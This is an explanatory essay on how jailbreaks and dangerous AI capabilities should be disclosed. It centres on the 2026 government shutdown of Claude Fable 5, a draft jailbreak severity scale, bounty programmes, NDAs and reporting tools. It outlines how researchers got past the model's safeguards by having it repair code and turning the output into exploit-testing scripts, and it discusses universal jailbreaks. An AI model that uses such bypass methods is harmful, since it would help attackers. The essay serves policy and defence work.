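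Secrecy also harms the public by limiting debate. In October 1949 a panel of scientists advised the US government against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Most Americans first heard that the government was considering the weapon when a senator mentioned it on television the following month. President Truman announced in January 1950 that work would go ahead, and the panel's report stayed secret for more than twenty years. Voters could have discussed whether to build the bomb without knowing how it worked.

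Officials sometimes used secrecy simply to avoid embarrassment. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the bomb project injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body gets rid of it, in most cases without telling them what it was. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, told staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The public learned the patients' names in 1993, when most of the patients were dead.

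## How far AI jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities resemble software flaws

Nuclear secrecy lasts until a government lifts it, whereas coordinated disclosure normally keeps a software flaw secret only until it is fixed. It is often unclear which approach suits a finding about an AI model. In June 2026, the US government and an AI company disagreed about how serious one such finding was, and the public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks.

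### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic, an American AI company, released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations, for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous, were among the most important. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

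Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak that day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) reports instead that Amazon went to the government before it told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan spoke to more than half a dozen people involved, so their version seems better supported. Amazon said publicly that governments often ask its advice on security risks and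 that it does not share the details.

On 12 June, officials telephoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The source said the officials cited a national security threat but gave no details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script testing the connection every minute, and the connection failed at 9:59 p.m.

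The administration blamed Anthropic. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials also felt that Anthropic should have known better. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the government had told the company this release would be the first test of an executive order on AI security signed on 2 June.

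People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Both sides may be describing the same phone calls, because Anthropic was arguing that there was nothing serious to fix, and an official who wanted the model offline within 90 minutes could easily have heard that as a refusal.

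Officials also gave two reasons for the order. Sacks cited a jailbreak that Anthropic could fix. But an official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. The second reason concerns what the model can do, and better classifiers on Fable 5 would not make government computers harder to attack.

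Few outsiders have read Amazon's report. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first programme for paying people who report flaws. She describes it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security. The researchers tested Fable 5 on code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris thought the model had done what defenders need and had not been jailbroken.

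Anthropic later said that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which goes slightly further than her account. The difference may be small in practice, because a script that proves a repair works often has to attempt the attack first.

Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that Fable 5's abilities were not unique (CyberScoop, *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). Moussouris acknowledges that her fellow signatories had not read the report, so the letter is useful evidence about what other models could do, but not about what Amazon found.

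Each of these accounts comes from someone with a stake. Anthropic had filed confidentially on 1 June to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to call the finding minor. The administration had been fighting the company for months over military use of its models, and the National Security Agency had reportedly wanted emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. That makes its warning more credible, because a shutdown would hurt its investment, although it also runs many systems that hackers might attack. Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, and she sits on an advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic chose her to read the report, and her company sells help with handling vulnerabilities.

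Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier to block the technique. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency judged the company's first changes inadequate. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both its old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". These statements may both be true, since safeguards that are strong overall can still let one technique through. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

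By then Anthropic had run the exploit demonstration on eight other models, and all of them could reproduce it, including some much weaker ones. On the published evidence, the finding looks minor and the order disproportionate, but neither Amazon's report nor the tests that the government says it ran have been published. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Active use by attackers is the usual reason for ending an embargo early, but nobody has produced evidence of it here, and Anthropic says officials never raised Chinese access in their talks.

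### The case for borrowing software's rules

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose that AI companies adopt the disclosure practices software makers already follow. They argue that coordinated disclosure should work for AI as it has for software, because outsiders keep finding jailbreaks and companies can usually fix them once they know.

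Coordinated disclosure works only if the researcher can work out whom to tell, someone can fix the problem, the fix arrives before attackers find the problem themselves, and publishing afterwards does more good than harm. How well these assumptions hold depends on the finding. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour in one model. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, and sometimes on several companies' models. A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that a model can substantially help with a serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, with or without a jailbreak.

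| Assumption | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak of several companies' models | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can fix it | Usually, if the developer runs the model on its own computers | In part, since similar jailbreaks may remain | Rarely, though developers can restrict access |
| The fix beats rediscovery | Often, if it takes days and not months | Doubtful | Only until another model catches up |
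| The affected parties can be found | Yes | The companies can, but not everyone with a downloaded copy | Only some of them |
| Publishing afterwards helps more than it harms | Probably | Yes in outline, but probably not with the prompts | Often, if the details stay private |

### What counts as a fix

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. One advantage of such a fix over a software patch is that it reaches every user at once, because Anthropic runs Fable 5 on computers it controls or rents. By contrast, almost all PHP servers were still unpatched a day after a fix for PHP came out.

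Another drawback of a stricter classifier is that it blocks some honest users, whereas a patch for a door lock doesn't usually keep out people who have a key. Suppose a company receives ten million coding requests a day, and 1,000 of them are attempts to use a known jailbreak. If a new classifier catches 99% of the attempts and wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of everything else, it stops 990 attackers' requests and about 50,000 honest ones. These figures are invented, but Anthropic acknowledges that its classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, so users get a weaker answer instead of none.

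Before the fix, Moussouris wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. She was too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique, but right about the effect on defenders. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* points out that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Such side effects may shrink with time. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

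Experts disagree about how fixable universal jailbreaks are. Google has said that jailbreaks require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and that a disclosure programme is therefore the wrong way to handle them. It relies on feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

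They could both be right, because blocking a class of jailbreaks is different from blocking all of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A hypothetical model might have 100 such jailbreaks, all equally easy to find, and an attacker might need ten days on average to find one. If the developer blocked only the reported one, the average would rise to 10.1 days. If the developer used the report to block a class of 60, it would rise to 25 days, which is a real improvement but wouldn't keep the attacker out.

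Perfect protection against jailbreaks is almost certainly impossible. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, and a safeguard that takes six months of skilled work to defeat is still very useful. So although Google's point is a good reason to expect more jailbreaks, it doesn't justify having no proper way to receive reports of them.

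A dangerous capability is even harder to deal with, because it is often useful to customers too. The ability to find vulnerabilities helps a hospital's security team as well as someone trying to steal the hospital's records. The usual response is to control who can use the capability. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which it published, describes how its members decide in advance how capable a model has to be before it could enable serious harm, test for that level, and add safeguards if the model reaches it. Anthropic did something similar when it released one model as both Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

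Other people can sometimes provide the missing fix. If a model is good at finding flaws in banking software, banks can use it to repair those flaws before criminals have a comparable model. This was the purpose of Project Glasswing. A health ministry can do much less in a few months about a model that helps with biological weapons.

None of these remedies works well once people can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it on their own machines. They can run it without the developer's classifiers, and a skilled user can often train it to stop refusing requests. The developer may publish a safer version but can't delete the old one from other people's computers. This matters less with ordinary software, because an administrator who runs an old version is usually the person at risk and has a reason to update, whereas someone using an old model to plan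 attacks would want to keep it.

### How much time there is, and whom to tell

A narrow jailbreak of a popular model is unlikely to stay secret for long. At least five other companies contacted officials about Fable 5 within three days of its release, according to Axios. Fox Business reports that they had also found a workaround, though it is unclear whether it was the same one. The well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator also claimed publicly to have broken the model. A 90-day embargo would therefore make little sense. Anthropic's fix took 18 days from the order to the lifting of controls, including time spent persuading several government departments.

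An attacker who wants a universal jailbreak can use any that works and does not need to rediscover the one a researcher reported. Keeping one jailbreak secret therefore protects less than keeping the PHP flaw secret did, and the time it gives developers is useful mainly if they use it to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

A company "rediscovers" a dangerous capability when it trains a model that can do what another company's model already does. Moussouris expected many foreign and downloadable models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. If so, defenders should probably spend those months fixing whatever the new model can find, because no one can extend this deadline the way a researcher can extend a disclosure deadline.

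A researcher who finds a narrow jailbreak can report it to the model's developer, which can inform any cloud companies that resell the model. If the jailbreak is universal, she has to reach each affected company, and may not know which models are affected without trying it on all of them. Some bounty programmes' non-disclosure agreements also leave it unclear whether she may tell a second company. When a model can be downloaded, nobody can notify everyone who has a copy, and some of those people are the ones she worries will misuse it.

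A model's dangerous capability affects anyone it might help someone attack, among others. Somebody has to choose which of them to help first, and the choice soon becomes political. According to Herrera and Nolan, Project Glasswing started in April with 12 partners and then added about 40 American software companies. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, which the administration approved, and then added about 50 others. The Washington Post reported that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the episode damaged trust between Anthropic and the government shortly before Fable 5 came out. The PHP team didn't have this problem, because a Linux distributor's nationality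 hardly affects whether its users need a patch.

### What publication adds

The strongest argument for publishing a software flaw is that customers then install the fix. This argument mostly doesn't apply to hosted AI models, because their users have nothing to install. Publication can still let outsiders check whether the fix works, help other developers look for the same weakness, and show customers and governments how often a company's safeguards fail. A general description of the weakness can provide most of these benefits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want more openness, would still let companies keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential.

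Prompts for a narrow jailbreak are probably safe to publish once the developer has blocked them, if no other system is vulnerable. Prompts for a universal jailbreak are more like a biological method, because they may keep working against downloaded models for years, and against the models of any company that was slow to respond.

Publishing evidence of a dangerous capability shows attackers which model to try. If only vetted users can reach that model, attackers gain little. The public learns that such models exist and that others will follow, which gives governments a reason to prepare. Researchers can often publish a test's results without its questions and answers. If anyone can download the model, however, the announcement advertises it to attackers, and waiting never makes publishing safe. The developer can best deal with the problem before release, but outside researchers usually get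 access only afterwards.

### A scale for severity

In June, nobody had an agreed way to rate the severity of Amazon's finding. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The idea comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

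The level depends on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many attack tasks the same technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
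| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is a CJS-0 whatever its other properties. Otherwise the assessor may raise the level but not lower it. The assessor might raise it because the jailbreak produced a single severe result, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because no mitigation will be available soon, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others. The ban on lowering the level stops a company from arguing down a score it dislikes, although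 the company still decides what to enter on each axis.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model to find the same flaw, the capability gain is zero, because every security scanner already detects it. The severity of a jailbreak therefore depends on what others can already do, even when the model does the same thing.

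This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but if one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' equally powerful models become less severe on the scale. Each developer can then truthfully say that its own failures add nothing, even though attackers have much better tools than they had a year earlier. A government might reasonably want a second measure that tracks the total capability available to attackers.

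It also matters that Anthropic drafted the scale. On its account of Amazon's finding, weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did, so the capability gain would be at or near zero. The finding cost Anthropic nineteen days of sales, but under the scale it would probably have counted as trivial. That doesn't make the scale wrong, and Amazon, which reported the finding, is one of the partners working on it. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the scale, warn that developers have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks in their own products. They want independent experts to hear appeals.

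The newsletter Resilient Cyber would give the scale to a neutral body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general, which the newsletter's author helped to found. The newsletter's more important objection is that the CJS scale could go wrong in the same way as CVSS. Organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to repair first, though the scores don't measure whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected machine matters. CISA has now stopped basing US agencies' repair deadlines on them. Similarly, a jailbreak that is a nuisance in a shop's customer-service chatbot may be an emergency in a model that can change a power company's live systems.

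### Whether the scale rewards secrecy

A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability. This is fair at any given moment, since a technique that only two people know is less dangerous than one on a public forum. But a company can keep a jailbreak's score down by getting the finder to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and then treat the fix as less urgent. A researcher who thinks the company is too slow can raise the score by publishing, which coordinated disclosure is supposed to prevent.

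Adding the axis scores together can also produce odd rankings. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4 and count equally. A confidential jailbreak that gives experts a major advantage, works on everything and succeeds at the first attempt scores 12. A public one that is just as broad and easy but gives attackers only a slight advantage scores 13. Yet the confidential one would do far more damage if it leaked, which could happen in an afternoon. The assessor can raise its level, but the scoring doesn't require it.

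A better arrangement might be to score each jailbreak twice, once under current conditions and once as if it were already public. Responders would use the first score to decide whether to act immediately and the second to set the deadline for a fix. CVSS already does something like this by putting a flaw's fixed properties in a base score and adjusting separately for things that change, such as whether an exploit is circulating.

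The draft covers only cyberattacks. No later version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and there is no obvious equivalent for biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies grading biological jailbreaks could draw on BioTIER, an existing standard, and they want published criteria detailed enough for an expert to apply. Publishing such detail is riskier in biology, because a precise list of the answers graded most dangerous would show readers what to look for.

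The Log4Shell reasoning also transfers badly to biology. A jailbreak that finds an old software flaw is nearly harmless partly because so many people have repaired the flaw. If a jailbroken model explains a method already published in a journal for making a pathogen more dangerous, the capability gain might again be zero, but the method would be as dangerous as ever. The model might also help someone who could not have followed the article. The highest scores on the cyber scale go to jailbreaks that speed up experts, but a biological version would probably have to give more weight to how much a jailbreak helps beginners.

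## Where AI researchers can report a finding, and on what terms

Outsiders who found a jailbreak long had no proper way to tell the company about it. In August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, though Anthropic was about to start one. By the second half of 2026 there were several ways to report such findings, but they differed a good deal in who could use them and what a researcher could say afterwards.

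### The main routes in late 2026

These details come from the companies' terms, an August 2026 essay by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that audits 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. A bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw, and an NDA is a non-disclosure agreement.

| Route | Who may use it | What it covers | May the researcher publish? | Do other affected companies hear? |
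|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Universal jailbreaks that beat a set biology test | Only with OpenAI's consent | The NDA doesn't clearly allow it |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Invited researchers who sign an NDA | Universal jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | The NDA doesn't clearly allow it |
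| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anyone | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | The researcher may tell them |
| CERT/CC | Anyone, anonymously if they prefer | Vulnerabilities in any company's system | Yes | CERT/CC can contact them |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Jailbreak data and defences | Outsiders take no part | Other members may |

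On 9 July OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty an ongoing programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the version that opened in April, required one prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Researchers with other kinds of jailbreak have to wait for a private campaign on their subject. The public safety programme that OpenAI (2026) launched in March excludes jailbreaks but pays for problems such as an attacker's text taking over a user's AI agent.

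Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports a top reward for ordinary software flaws that is more than three times what OpenAI offers for a universal biology jailbreak. The difference may partly reflect how much criminals would pay for such a flaw.

Anthropic's main bounty programme also excludes jailbreaks. In the policy it published in May 2026, Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address, with enough detail to reproduce the problem. Since May 2025 it has also accepted reports from people who find universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media and other public forums, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). So Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they write that someone outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to take a weapons jailbreak.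 But they are right that the email address isn't a safe route, because Anthropic promises very little to people who use it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. They tried Google's feedback buttons, but received no acknowledgement and had no way to describe the method behind a bad answer. SpaceXAI offers an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of extremely dangerous answers, and received only an automatic reply. One case doesn't show how SpaceXAI treats everyone, and the company may have fixed the problem without replying. But a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether to keep waiting or warn somebody else.

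CERT/CC is probably the best existing route for reporting a flaw that affects several companies, though its process developed around flaws that somebody can patch. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were much less likely than software security experts to have heard of CERT/CC. In their audit of 12 reporting systems, only CERT/CC's and two others allow anonymous reports. CISA's form does not, and it has at least 18 required fields, compared with 13 on CERT/CC's. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the researcher has already gone public or is about to, although recipients need to know this to decide which reports are urgent.

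Government AI institutes mostly test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its release and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours, according to *Policy Pulse*. The public learned of this because OpenAI disclosed it when it released the model. Neither the UK institute nor its American counterpart, CAISI, runs any of the 12 audited systems, which suggests that outsiders have no well-known way to reach either institute.

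The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share jailbreaks and defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they share. Until they do, a researcher who reports a universal jailbreak to OpenAI can't assume that Google DeepMind will hear about it.

### The dispute over NDAs

Companies want NDAs because a working jailbreak for biological weapons could do serious harm if it became public before it was fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to how much the agreements cover and how long they last. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without its consent. OpenAI's covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

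There are good reasons to keep some of this secret permanently. OpenAI's five questions presumably reveal what it considers most dangerous, and old prompts may still work on downloaded models. Neither reason applies to disclosing only that somebody defeated the biology safeguards in May and that the company took three weeks to fix them. Without such disclosures, legislators deciding whether to require outside testing see only the results that companies choose to publish.

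The agreements also make it harder to warn other companies. If a chemist in OpenAI's programme finds a prompt that also works on a Google model, her NDA doesn't clearly let her tell Google. She can ask OpenAI for permission, but then she is relying on it to help a competitor. If OpenAI had rejected her application, she wouldn't have been bound by the NDA and could have written to both companies.

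Some researchers refuse to sign NDAs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one who wrote on a discussion site that an NDA in this field was "a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many capable testers stay away, and the companies don't seem to have published how many people apply or drop out.

Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a company can manage without an NDA. Anthropic opened it when Fable 5 returned in July, and it pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is more open than the weapons programme because the government had just forced Anthropic to take the model down, and the company needed to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks well. The timing fits that explanation, but a leaked biological method is also much harder to defend against than a leaked cyber one. That could justify a longer embargo for biology, but it hardly justifies permanent silence about every finding.

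When Anthropic finds a flaw in somebody else's software, it keeps more control over publication than it gives the people in its weapons programme. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* allows it to publish sooner if that would help defenders deal with an attack in progress, or later if a fix is unusually hard to install.

Anthropic has also relaxed confidentiality terms before. In May 2026 it let Project Glasswing's partners tell regulators, industry bodies and the public about the vulnerabilities they had found, subject to the usual disclosure practices (Quartz, 2026). American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* explains that this mattered to small banks because JPMorganChase, the only bank among the launch partners that Anthropic named, could now formally warn others about flaws in software they also used. Congressman Josh Gottheimer argued that "No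 entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar exceptions in jailbreak NDAs, so that researchers could tell governments and other affected companies about a jailbreak, and could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The exception for governments should name the institutes that a researcher may contact, because few companies would want a working weapons jailbreak to reach every intelligence service in the world.

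### FLARE-AI and the 2025 proposal behind it

A researcher who is free to warn everyone still has to fill in many forms. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. On 1 July they released FLARE-AI, a free website where a researcher can write one report for all of them.

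A person reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site directs the person to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and a researcher can fill in up to 30.

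The site then produces a file that other organisations' computers can read and sort automatically. If the report names a model, the site suggests sending the report to the model's developer and to relevant coordinators, security agencies and incident databases. The researcher can change this list, or download the report and send it herself. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy of the report.

The design came from the audit and from consultations with 49 experts at 32 organisations in the summer of 2025. Researchers wanted a short form, while companies wanted a detailed one. Existing forms ranged from 7 fields for one of OpenAI's to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Developers explained that they often can't reproduce a flaw from the model's name alone. They also need to know the version, and whether the person used the model on the company's website or inside another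 company's product.

At launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. A researcher with an urgent finding would still have needed to contact the developer directly. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. They consulted mostly North American and European organisations.

The suggested recipients could also be a problem, because FLARE-AI selects relevant incident databases by default and some incident databases exist to make flaws public. Someone reporting an unfixed universal jailbreak should remove those databases from the list. It would be safer if the site did this automatically for any report of a working, unfixed attack.

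FLARE-AI builds on a 2025 paper by 34 authors, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The paper proposed a standard report, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, bounties for a wider range of flaws, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The Center would pass reports to everyone affected, set the length of embargoes, and help companies that needed more time. FLARE-AI supplies the standard report and the beginnings of a delivery system, but nobody there sets embargoes or settles disputes over whether a flaw is serious.

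### Would a clearinghouse for jailbreaks work?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year from people whose identities it had checked, grade them on a common scale, and tell all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would pay and credit the researcher. It would also publish how often people found jailbreaks in each model and how long the fixes took.

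The companies would fund the bounties, but the proposal does not specify who would pay the staff. If the companies also paid the staff, a company that disliked its grades could threaten to leave. Having each company commit to a fee for several years would reduce this risk, as would an endowment like the one Microsoft gave IBBIS.

Grading would cause arguments whoever paid for it. *Policy Pulse* describes how the security firm Wiz reported one type of flaw in six AI coding assistants. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed it, and two smaller companies were still working on it in July. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, although it had added a related warning to its product nine days before it received the report. Companies will probably disagree even more about jailbreaks, which are harder to define. Companies have an interest in low grades, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both find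 jailbreaks themselves, have some interest in high ones, which is a good reason to use outside specialists.

A clearinghouse would also be an attractive target for thieves. FLARE-AI avoids this problem by storing nothing centrally, but an organisation that grades jailbreaks and hosts data for training classifiers has to keep some of them. Suppose it receives 100 universal jailbreaks a year and each takes 30 days to fix. A thief would find about eight at any time if the organisation deletes each one after the fix, but 300 after three years if it keeps them all, and many of those may still work on downloaded models. Keeping the old ones on offline computers would be safer, though less convenient for the people who train classifiers.

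The recipients could also leak jailbreaks. If the clearinghouse tells 15 companies and agencies about a jailbreak for 30 days, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it per day, as in the embargo model, the chance of a leak is about 4%. With 100 jailbreaks a year, we would expect roughly four leaks. The clearinghouse could reduce leaks by testing each jailbreak first and telling only the companies whose models it worked on.

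The hardest problem is that a clearinghouse couldn't make companies act. FAR.AI, the nonprofit Gleave runs, tests models for several developers and knows many of their staff. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies still dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee to act. A clearinghouse couldn't safely threaten to publish a biology jailbreak if a company missed a deadline, so it would have to rely on milder pressure, such as publishing how long each company had left serious reports open.

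Companies may have a legal reason to ignore reports, because a written record of a known risk could help someone who later sues for negligence. A clearinghouse would create that record whether or not the company replied, so ignoring a report would protect the company less. Some companies might decline to join for the same reason. Regulation could help. An Illinois law signed in July will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have yearly independent safety audits from 2028, and an auditor could ask to see overdue reports.

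### Legal risk to the researcher

Researchers looking for a jailbreak usually ask a model for things its developer forbids, so the developer can close their accounts and might sue. Some companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow certain rules. Anthropic's covers good-faith research under its bounty policy, but Anthropic alone decides what counts as good faith. The policy also excludes jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether someone who emails one to the company has any protection.

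Longpre and Appel propose that companies promise not to sue a researcher unless there is evidence that the researcher broke their published rules for testing. They also point out that terms of service often ban reverse engineering and automatic data collection, which can deter legitimate testers. For example, a researcher who tries 10,000 variations of a prompt is likely to use a script, which a ban on automatic data collection could prohibit.

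A company's promise doesn't bind a prosecutor. Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law in the Boston case, depends on whether a person had authorisation to use a computer, and AI agents have made that harder to judge. *Policy Pulse* describes an appeal in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over whether an agent may log in with a customer's own password after Amazon has forbidden it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that the agent stands in the customer's place and so has authorisation, but he considers the outcome unsettled. The ruling could affect researchers who use agents to search for flaws.

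In Britain, a reform that would give security researchers a defence against hacking charges was stalled in July. Campaigners for the reform said the version under discussion would not cover bug bounty hunting or writing a proof of concept.

Researchers can reduce their risk by collecting no more dangerous material than they need. Anthropic's rules for software research forbid exploiting a flaw further than necessary to prove it exists, which is a sensible limit for jailbreaks too. A bounty that requires answers to five dangerous questions encourages researchers to collect more dangerous material, though participants have the company's permission to do so.

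### What governments have promised

The US executive order of 2 June also gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in consultation with the National Security Agency and CISA, to coordinate how organisations find, check and repair software vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. It is therefore probably the wrong place for a researcher to report a biology jailbreak.

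The deadline passed in early July. That month Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, warned that the new body might look like a clearinghouse but work "like a committee", gathering information and then stalling when the hard part began. HackerOne runs bounty programmes for other companies, so it has a commercial interest in how governments handle flaw reports. But the PHP flaw took ten weeks to fix, which fits Cohen's point that the slow part comes after discovery.

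On 9 November a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. The text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits them in general terms to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and early signs of serious harm, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. A universal jailbreak might count as an early sign, but the declaration doesn't specify this or set a deadline for telling anyone.

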